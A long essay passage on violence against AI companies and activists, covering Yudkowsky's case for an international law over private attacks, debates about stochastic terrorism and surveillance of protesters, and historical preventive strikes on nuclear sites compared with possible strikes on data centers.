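Yudkowsky wrote *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* after the attack on Altman's home. He argues that private violence cannot do what an international ban would. If Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, which he heads, its owners would replace him. If a government ruined one AI company, others would buy the chips it had planned to use. If one researcher died, someone else would make a different advance a few months later. He compares attacking an AI company to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which does not help the child no matter how desperate the parent is or how certain of the diagnosis.

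Yudkowsky also holds that lawful force differs in kind from private violence, because people can avoid it by following the rules, as they do when they pay their taxes. Most people therefore feel safer around someone who calls for a law than around someone who calls for fighting in the streets. He wants Altman to fear nothing worse than a law against building superintelligence, which Altman could obey. MIRI's draft treaty follows the same principle by letting only member governments carry out Protective Actions.

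Other people who fear extinction have reached the same conclusion. *Rejecting violence as an AI safety strategy* notes that AI developers work on several continents and that states and companies would easily win a physical fight. *You can't trust violence* argues that attacks would discredit the movement, give governments an excuse to suppress dissent, and make AI a matter of national security, which would make international cooperation harder. It also counts serious property damage as violence because a fire meant for a building can kill someone inside, which would rule out burning a data center even at night.

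PauseAI forbids all illegal activity, and Holly Elmore, who leads its American branch, says she expelled Stop AI's founders for wanting to break the law. PauseAI says Moreno-Gama posted 34 messages on its server over two years, none of which explicitly called for violence. Stop AI says he joined its online forum, asked whether talking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when the group told him it would.

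Some readers of Yudkowsky's essay were uneasy that its argument depends so much on violence being useless, and asked whether he would approve of terrorism if it worked. One reported that he had said no and had linked to an older essay of his, which argues that people should not trust themselves to decide that the ends justify the means. Another reader thought the comparison with puppies would not persuade an attacker, who probably believes that Altman is speeding up the race and that removing him would buy time. Even a few months' delay might look worthwhile to someone who expects everyone to die. Yudkowsky's best answer is that violence also makes a treaty less likely, and he thinks only a treaty can save anyone.

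Readers also objected to the distinction between states and private people. One cited the English Parliament's war against Charles I, in which rebels claimed to be upholding the law against a king who was breaking it. Another asked what people should do if the law refuses to act. This question is hard for anyone who believes extinction is close, because the law Yudkowsky wants does not exist yet. But it does not justify private attacks, because setting fire to an executive's gate does not make an unwilling government more likely to ban superintelligence.

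### Whether predictions of extinction invite violence

Critics of the movement think these disclaimers are not enough. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, told Goldman that nobody should be surprised if someone turns to extreme action when Yudkowsky and others keep insisting that extinction is imminent. She thinks apocalyptic talk can radicalize young, anxious followers "even without explicit calls for violence". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, also blamed the rhetoric of "doomers" for the attack on Altman's home.

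This criticism concerns the prediction of extinction rather than the proposed remedy, so it would apply even if Yudkowsky had never mentioned airstrikes. It also applies to some heads of AI companies. Altman, for example, signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. When he asked the public to calm the debate after the attack, Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* asked who had inflamed it.

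Some people call this kind of influence "stochastic terrorism", meaning speech that makes an attack likely although nobody can predict who will carry it out. Suppose ten million people hear that AI will probably kill everyone, and one of them attacks an executive as a result. Each listener had only a one in ten million chance of becoming the attacker, an effect too small for any survey or laboratory experiment to detect. The attacker might also have found another cause without the speech. This makes the charge very hard to prove or disprove for any particular book or essay.

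Yudkowsky replies that people should not have to stop discussing an important danger because a disturbed person might react badly to it. He writes that movement leaders should ask their followers to behave but cannot succeed every time. His reply is reasonable if the danger is real and discussing it helps to reduce it. A critic who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy sees only the risk that someone will react badly.

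*You can't trust violence* notes that environmentalists have warned of disaster for decades, yet so-called ecoterrorism has mostly been property damage. It suggests that movements usually turn violent because their members have been violently oppressed, not because of their beliefs, but acknowledges that the bombing of abortion clinics is a counterexample. The bombers believed they were preventing murders. A person who thinks an AI company is about to kill everyone could reason the same way, so abortion is a closer parallel here than climate change.

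Research on protest has examined how violence affects a cause more than what leads someone to attack. A reader of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* cited a 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues of experiments in which people read news reports about protests. Reports of nonviolent protest raised support for the cause by about a quarter of a standard deviation, while reports of violent protest lowered it by 0.04, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.12, so the true effect of the violent reports could be zero or slightly positive. This suggests that peaceful protest works better, but it does not establish that violence backfires. Another reader objected that such studies miss how violent groups intimidate people, and that few researchers want to publish a finding that violence works. Activists also cite the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who found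 that nonviolent campaigns succeed more often, but those campaigns sought independence or regime change rather than a rule about one technology.

The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) reported in May that the most extreme online rhetoric against AI had "materialized" over the previous month in attacks on individuals. The timing is consistent with rhetoric leading to violence, but attacks also prompt angry posts, and the center found that online hostility follows the news. Political violence was also already rising for other reasons. Princeton SPIA (2026) found that threats against American officials had spiked in 2025, before any of the 2026 attacks over AI.

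Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against grouping people who want to regulate AI with people who want to destroy technology by force. Lubrano recalled that the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the nineteenth century, became violent after their complaints were ignored. If that is right, silencing people who warn about AI might make violence more likely.

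### Watching the activists

After the attack on Altman's home, the U.S. attorney in San Francisco said that prosecutors would treat it as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to change public policy by force. Police have also begun to look for threats before attacks happen. According to *New Intel Bureau Eyes AI Data Center Critics*, one police intelligence bureau monitors posts critical of data centers, apparently because of the Indianapolis shooting. The bureau found a post warning of "thousands more rounds" if officials kept voting for data centers. Gizchina reports that police in Philadelphia are also watching such posts, and that critics accuse them of treating people with ordinary concerns as dangerous.

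AI companies also monitor threats themselves. Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, advertised for a specialist to search social media and the dark web for threats to its staff. Boguslaw, an investigative reporter writing in The American Prospect, found a later advertisement that listed "activism" alongside terrorism and crime among the global threats to track. Anthropic told The Wall Street Journal that it follows "concerning behavior over time" through a person-of-interest process, and the newspaper reported that the company had been tracking several people before it reported them to police. Anthropic's security team once learned that a protest would start early and rerouted an executive to a hotel's service entrance.

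Boguslaw calls this a "pre-crime" approach and objects that it could label ordinary civic opposition as extremism. A legal expert quoted in Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* warned that as AI companies become more hated, they will feel pressure to report people the police should not be targeting. Anthropic did not respond to Boguslaw's request for comment. Its concern for its staff is understandable after the attack on Altman's home, and avoiding a protest does not harm the protesters. Putting activism on the same list as terrorism is harder to defend, unless the company has a clear rule for distinguishing protesters from attackers.

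Anthropic reported a man to San Francisco police for telling Claude that he had bought a rifle and had the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". The man told The San Francisco Standard that he was joking. Anthropic refused to show police the messages, citing its policy. A company may have good reasons to protect its users' conversations, but without the messages the police had little chance of working out whether he was serious.

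Monitoring may also deprive the companies of some of their best sources. When Kirchner disappeared in 2025, the person who wrote *You can't trust violence* phoned several AI companies to warn their security teams, despite thinking that AI companies are endangering everyone. Activists who expect those teams to put them on a list will be less inclined to make such a call.

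## What followed public calls to bomb nuclear sites

No state is known to have attacked a data center to stop a dangerous AI, but states have attacked nuclear sites to keep a country from building a bomb since 1942, when British commandos tried and failed to wreck a plant in occupied Norway that supplied Germany's nuclear program. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks on nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Sabotaging an unfinished AI project would be more like bombing an unfinished reactor than like the standoff between two nuclear powers that gave MAIM its name.

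In the 1950s some prominent Americans publicly called for preventive strikes on the Soviet Union. The New York Times reported in June 1950 that Secretary of State Dean Acheson had ruled out preventive war, and the United States did not attack. Yudkowsky's essay never received a comparable official rebuff.

### Osirak and the Begin Doctrine

Israel bombed Osirak, a reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad, on June 7, 1981. Chatham House's *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran’s nuclear programme* (2024) describes an earlier Israeli campaign that assassinated Iraqi nuclear scientists and tried to sabotage Iraq's facilities. Fuhrmann writes that in 1977 Israel asked Iran to discuss joint strikes on Iraq's nuclear program. Iran wasn't interested until Iraq invaded it in September 1980. Days later, Iranian jets hit Osirak and did minor damage.

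Israeli ministers and generals argued in private about the 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor. Amos Yadlin, who flew in the raid and later headed Israel's military intelligence, gives the main objections in *The Begin Doctrine* (2018). A failed raid would be humiliating, as the United States had found in 1980 when it tried to rescue its hostages in Tehran. Israel might face sanctions or war, and Iraq might simply rebuild. Yadlin adds that because bombing a running reactor can spread radioactive material, Israel had to attack before Osirak started up, when few other governments would accept that the danger justified an attack. Public campaigners play no part in his account of the decision.

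Israel argued its case publicly only after the raid. The government had decided not to claim responsibility, but Prime Minister Menachem Begin did, apparently because an election was coming. Berenji (2025), in *Why Israel’s security doctrine won’t help it achieve strategic stability*, recalls that Begin invoked the Holocaust while defending the raid against critics who included President Reagan. In a letter to the Security Council, quoted at length by Chachko (2018) in *The Al-Kibar Strike*, Israel explained that the reactor had been about to start up and that its pilots had attacked on a Sunday so that foreign experts would be away. (Fuhrmann nonetheless counts a French civilian among the eleven dead.) The letter ended with a promise that Israel would never allow an enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction against it, which turned the reasoning behind one attack into a declared policy,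 known as the Begin Doctrine.

The UN Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's raid, with the United States voting in favor. *Resolution 487* (1981) noted that Iraq belonged to the NPT and had accepted inspections of all its nuclear activities, while Israel had never joined. It declared Iraq entitled to redress and called on Israel to refrain from "any such acts or threats thereof", so it rejected the doctrine as well as the raid. But the Council imposed no sanctions, which Iraq's foreign minister attributed to American protection.

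Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had found nothing wrong at Osirak, but Israel bombed the reactor anyway because it did not trust Iraq's intentions. A government that remembers this might doubt that opening its data centers to inspectors would protect them from attack.

### Syria and the uses of silence

The Begin Doctrine did not deter Syria from building a nuclear reactor. According to Herzog (2018), in *Israel’s 2007 Strike on Syrian Nuclear Reactor*, Syria had been building a secret reactor at al-Kibar for about five years when Israel discovered it. Syria had responded to the risk of attack by hiding the project. The doctrine may still have deterred other governments, since one that dropped its nuclear plans for fear of Israel would be unlikely to announce it. But other countries also responded by making their programs harder to hit. Yadlin writes that Israel's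 enemies learned from the two raids, and that centrifuges, the machines Iran uses to enrich uranium, are easier to disperse, hide and protect than a reactor.

Hardly anyone knew that the al-Kibar reactor existed, so nobody could campaign publicly for a strike on it. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the Air Force could do so easily, but expected "severe blowback" from attacking a sovereign country without warning or an announced justification. Israel bombed the reactor alone in September 2007 and did not admit doing so until 2018.

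Israel deliberately stayed silent about the 2007 strike. In 1981 Iraq was busy fighting Iran and had no missiles that could reach Israel, but in 2007 Syria had missiles, chemical weapons and a border with Israel. Yadlin argues that Israel's silence let President Bashar al-Assad deny that anything important had happened, so he did not have to retaliate. Syria bulldozed what was left of the site.

Yudkowsky and MIRI's researchers would have trouble copying this secrecy, because their plans call for openness about the use of force. That openness might prevent misunderstandings, but it would also make an attack harder for the victim to ignore. Secrecy may not be possible in any case, because customers notice within minutes when a commercial data center goes down.

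Few governments condemned the 2007 attack, and the Security Council did not debate it. This could mean that the norm against preventive strikes had weakened since 1981. It could also be because Syria had broken its obligations by hiding the reactor, North Korea had helped build it, and Israel had told its main allies about the attack beforehand. Chachko warns against treating other governments' silence as approval. A practice becomes customary international law only if states follow it because they believe it is lawful, and Israel has never published a legal justification for the attack. A public essay defending such strikes might therefore offer governments a general rule they can accept, which a secret strike cannot do.

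Outsiders had trouble identifying even a destroyed reactor. According to DW, the IAEA concluded only in 2011 that the building had "very likely" been a reactor. After a strike on a data center, inspectors would have to establish what software had been running on computers that no longer worked.

### Which programs states attack

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which one country struck another's nuclear infrastructure or seriously considered it. In statistical tests, three conditions made this more likely: the two countries had fought each other before, the target was highly autocratic, and their foreign policy interests diverged.

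For past violent conflict, Fuhrmann and Kreps report a coefficient of 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.9 to 4.8. The effect is clearly above zero but could be modest or very large. Another team later reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same figure. This rules out a calculation error but does not test whether Fuhrmann and Kreps chose the right cases.

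Neither fear of retaliation nor fear of international condemnation appeared to hold governments back, but some of Fuhrmann's own examples suggest otherwise. In the 1980s Indian leaders planned to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, and Indira Gandhi approved a strike before calling it off at the last minute. India held back partly because officials feared "the international community would condemn us". India still belongs in the data because it seriously considered an attack. An analysis that counts serious plans together with actual strikes could easily miss a norm that stops governments from carrying out attacks but not from planning them.

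All three conditions concern how threatening the target looks. If data centers follow the same pattern, a writer who persuades a government that a rival's AI could destroy it may do more to bring about a strike than one who argues that strikes are legitimate. Yudkowsky's prediction of extinction might then matter more than his sentence about airstrikes. But his warning covers every country's AI, and governments have not treated every country's nuclear program as a threat. Israel did not attack Algeria's nuclear plants, partly because the two countries had never fought a major war, and Fuhrmann calls it unthinkable that the United States would have bombed British plants in the 1950s. Governments that accepted Yudkowsky's argument might still apply it mainly to their enemies.

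The study covers only targets without nuclear weapons, so it provides little evidence about a strike on China or the United States. A few states have considered or attempted attacks on a nuclear power's facilities. The Soviet Union seriously considered striking China's nuclear facilities during a border crisis in 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test. Libya wanted to hit Israel's Dimona reactor in 1981 but could not find a partner. Iraq fired missiles at Dimona during the 1991 Gulf War and missed by a wide margin. Before China had a bomb, President Kennedy's advisers considered attacking its program with Taiwanese saboteurs or even tactical nuclear weapons. The United States decided against it, partly because of the military consequences.

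Fuhrmann and Kreps did not test whether newspaper articles or speeches made an attack more likely. This would be hard to test because people write more about bombing a program when it already frightens their government.

### What the raid did to Iraq's program

Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, but people still argue about whether this kept Iraq further from a bomb. Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) found in *Revisiting Osirak* that the raid forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route, but also triggered a secret weapons program that had not existed before. That program was grossly inefficient, yet by 1991 it had brought Iraq to the threshold of a nuclear weapon.

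The Osirak reactor was less dangerous than Israel believed. In the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer writes that Iraq did not intend to make plutonium for weapons there, but wanted to gain expertise that would be useful if it later acquired a better reactor that inspectors did not monitor. Israel was therefore right to suspect an interest in weapons but wrong about the reactor's purpose. A government could similarly misjudge the purpose of a foreign data center.

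Iraq responded to the Osirak raid by expanding its nuclear program from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion, according to figures from the political scientist Dan Reiter quoted in Hot Air's *The Osirak attack backfired and so will an attack on Iran* (2012). An article from the Modern War Institute treats the raid as an example of what West Point professor Scott Silverstone calls the preventive war paradox, in which an attack succeeds militarily but leaves the attacker less secure in the long run.

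Yadlin disagrees, pointing out that neither Iraq nor Syria ever got a bomb and that both programs fell further behind than any technical estimate would have predicted. If Israel had not bombed al-Kibar, the Islamic State might have seized the reactor when it captured the area. But Yadlin also credits later events, including the 2003 invasion of Iraq and Syria's civil war. The 1991 Gulf War also interrupted Iraq's secret program when it was close to success. If Saddam Hussein had not invaded Kuwait, the strike on Osirak might have led to the Iraqi bomb it was meant to prevent.

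Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the target's program is. A country just starting out may decide that rebuilding is too expensive, and suppliers may refuse to help it again. A country that has mastered every step of making nuclear fuel can rebuild quickly, and an attack may persuade doubtful leaders that they need a bomb. In AI, the United States and China clearly resemble the advanced country, while most of the outsiders in MIRI's scenarios resemble the beginner. But a country already racing to build AI has less room to speed up than Iraq, which had been spending little and could increase its effort many times over. Such a country could still move its work into secret military sites and take fewer precautions.

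### The public case for bombing Iran

Iran is the best test of public advocacy, because people argued for bombing its nuclear sites for years before anyone did. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig, who had recently worked at the Pentagon, published "Time to Attack Iran" in Foreign Affairs at the start of 2012. He argued that a carefully designed American strike would be less dangerous than a nuclear-armed Iran. According to PBS, the article helped start that year's debate.

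The replies came quickly. In *Not Time to Attack Iran*, Colin Kahl, another former Pentagon official, compared Kroenig's case to the one for invading Iraq a decade earlier. Another response in Foreign Affairs criticized Kroenig's proposal as too limited and called for a larger operation that would also destabilize the Iranian government, which made a limited strike look moderate by comparison. Kahl and Kroenig continued their debate in person, as Kattan reported in *Kahl and Kroenig Debate Timing and Utility of Iran Strike*. Kahl was then a senior fellow at CNAS, which published Stokes's report on China fourteen years later.

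CISAC's *The Flawed Logic of Striking Iran* accused Kroenig of contradicting himself about how much risk Iran's leaders would take. He expected them to behave aggressively once they had a bomb, yet his plan depended on their responding cautiously to an attack. Proposals to bomb data centers can have the same weakness if their supporters expect a government to be reckless enough to build a machine that could kill everyone, but hope it will be cautious enough not to start a war after a strike.

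John Bolton, a former American ambassador to the United Nations, made a much blunter case in the New York Times on March 26, 2015, while American diplomats were negotiating with Iran. In *To Stop Iran's Bomb, Bomb Iran*, Bolton (2015) called for an attack combined with support for the Iranian opposition and regime change. In the passage excerpted by the news digest Daily Alert, he held up Israel's earlier raids on Iraq and Syria as models, although the Security Council had condemned the raid on Iraq. He said that an attack could set Iran back three to five years without destroying every site.

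The Intercept (2015) noticed that the online version of Bolton's essay linked its mention of Osirak to material that undermined his claim, which suggests that someone at the newspaper had doubts. *The Reckless Man's Case for Bombing Iran*, published in The Atlantic, accepted that newspapers may print calls for war but objected that Bolton had not dealt with the dangers. Yudkowsky and Stokes did better by that standard, since both said openly that their proposals could lead to war.

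Consortium News' *NYT Publishes Call to Bomb Iran* (2015) made the more basic objection that Americans treated such incitement as normal discussion. The Washington Post had run a similar essay by Joshua Muravchik two weeks earlier. Neither essay seems to have harmed its author much, and Bolton became President Trump's national security adviser in 2018. His influence on policy is less clear. The United States and other powers reached a nuclear agreement with Iran less than four months after his essay. Trump had long threatened to abandon the agreement, and he did so soon after Bolton joined the White House. Bolton left after seventeen months, during which the United States did not strike Iran's nuclear sites.

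The U.S. government had also been considering force independently of Bolton. President Obama had said that all options were on the table. The Air Force received its first 30,000-pound bombs for deeply buried targets in 2011, before either Kroenig's article or Bolton's essay. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was publicly threatening Iran by 2012. Outside writers did not introduce the idea of using force, though they gave these leaders arguments for it and may have made it more familiar to voters.

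### June 2025 and after

Israel attacked Iran on June 13, 2025, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites nine days later. By then Israel had badly damaged Iran's air defenses and its Lebanese ally Hezbollah. That damage explains the timing much better than Bolton's 2015 essay does, and Bolton had fallen out with Trump years earlier. In Israel, Netanyahu was both the chief public advocate for action and the person who made the decision. In Washington, years of debate may have made it easier for Trump to order the strikes, but there is no public record of an article changing the decision.

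The Security Council condemned the attack on Osirak but did not condemn these attacks. The United States had taken part in them and holds a veto, so the lack of condemnation shows little about what other governments thought.

As with Osirak, experts immediately disagreed about the effect. Chellaney (2025), in *Israel's preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear*, warned four days into the war that Israel might have made an Iranian bomb inevitable. Fields, in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*, recalled that the earlier raid had driven Iraq's program underground. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's program at a few months, while the Pentagon later said it was closer to two years. Both estimates are shorter than the three to five years Bolton had promised.

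Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA in July. After that, inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which Iran could turn into weapons-grade material fairly quickly. The strikes destroyed equipment but also made the remaining program harder to see, much as Braut-Hegghammer had warned in 2011. Eight months later, the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again. Iran is not known to have built a bomb, but it is too early to say that Chellaney was wrong, since Iraq took ten years after Osirak to get close to one.

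### What the public would support

Public argument could also affect decisions by changing what voters will accept. Political scientists have tested this with survey experiments that give randomly chosen groups slightly different descriptions of the same situation. In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013), Tomz and Weeks told several hundred British adults and about a thousand Americans that a country was developing nuclear weapons, and asked whether they would support a strike on its nuclear sites.

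About a third of British respondents and half of Americans supported a strike when the target country was not a democracy. Support was about 13 percentage points lower in Britain and 11 points lower in the United States when the target was a democracy. Respondents saw a democracy as less of a threat and thought it more immoral to attack one. Their expectations about a strike's downsides or chances of success mattered less. Later researchers found similar results in many countries, though some have argued that part of the effect comes from assumptions about the race of the target's people.

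These results fit the historical pattern Fuhrmann and Kreps found. They also suggest that many Americans need little persuading to support a preventive strike on an autocratic country. A writer who wanted their support for bombing a Chinese data center would probably win more of it by describing China's government than by explaining how AI works.

Criticism can also lower support for force. Polls had long shown that Americans favored drone strikes, apparently regardless of what critics said. In *International law, military effectiveness, and public support for drone strikes*, Kreps and Wallace (2016) tested whether criticism affected that support. They surveyed about 2,000 American adults in September 2013, according to OpenGlobalRights' *International law and US public support for drone strikes*. Peace Science Digest's *International Influence on U.S. Public Support for Drone Strikes* reports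 that legal objections from international organizations changed people's views more than the government's assurances that the strikes were legal and effective.

Approval from international organizations can increase public support for force. *International approval shapes public perceptions of drone warfare* (Hanchett, 2022) describes a survey by Kreps and two doctoral students at Cornell. People supported drone strikes more and thought them more legitimate if a body such as the United Nations had approved them. In a similar experiment in Brazil and China, UN approval affected support for force more than whether the target was a democracy did. A treaty that authorized strikes on data centers could therefore make the strikes more popular as well as easier to justify, while a condemnation like the one Israel received in 1981 could reduce support for them.

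People answering a survey about an imaginary country face no risk of war, so their support might collapse in a real crisis or rise in a panic. Voters had no say in the strikes of 1981 and 2007, because their governments kept the plans secret. No published survey appears to have asked whether people would support an attack on a foreign data center.

### How far the comparison goes

Large data centers, like nuclear sites, are expensive, slow to build and easy to see. Fuhrmann notes that Iraq and Syria each depended on a single main site when Israel attacked, and that an attack is much less likely to succeed when a country has several. The AI industry has dozens of large data centers, so it looks more like Iran's program, which was spread over several sites, than Iraq's. A single huge training run might still depend on one site, and an attacker who knew which one could target it as Israel targeted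 Osirak, Iraq's main site.

Nuclear sites and AI data centers both have civilian uses, but to very different degrees. Osirak was officially a civilian research reactor, and West German engineers were helping to build Iran's Bushehr power plant when Iraq bombed it during the 1980s. Neither had begun operating, so their loss hardly affected daily life. A large data center may be running hospital records and payment systems for several countries when it is bombed. However, the danger of radioactive fallout gives states a reason to protect nuclear plants that does not apply to data centers. It also gave Israel a deadline in 1981, because bombing Osirak after it began operating could have spread radioactive material.

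Governments own most of the nuclear sites that other states have attacked, while private companies own most data centers. An attack on an American company's site in the Gulf would harm the host country, the company and its foreign customers, and any of them might want a response. Assad could decide by himself to keep quiet about al-Kibar, but several governments and a company that has to report its losses to investors would find it much harder to agree to do the same.

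Nuclear weapons also have physical thresholds that experts can measure, and AI has no agreed equivalent. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and inspectors can tell how highly a country has enriched its uranium. These measurements make clear what a dispute is about, but they do not settle what a country intends. In 2007 American intelligence agencies concluded with high confidence that Iran had stopped its weapons program four years earlier, yet Iran was still enriching uranium that it could later use for weapons.

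The most important difference from nuclear sites is that software can be copied. When Israel destroyed Osirak, Iraq lost the reactor but kept its scientists and what they knew. A trained AI model is a set of numbers called weights. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Once a company has copied the weights elsewhere, bombing the data center that produced them destroys computers but not the model. Running a large model still takes specialized chips, so an attack could limit how many copies run at once, but the owner could rent chips in another country.

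A state that wanted to stop a particular model would therefore have to attack before training finished, and perhaps much earlier, because developers save copies during training. This would make Yadlin's dilemma worse than it was for reactors. Israel could see Osirak approaching completion and knew roughly when it would start up. A government watching a data center from outside might have only a few weeks between the start of a training run and the first copy worth stealing, and the only evidence it could show other countries might be the building's high electricity use.
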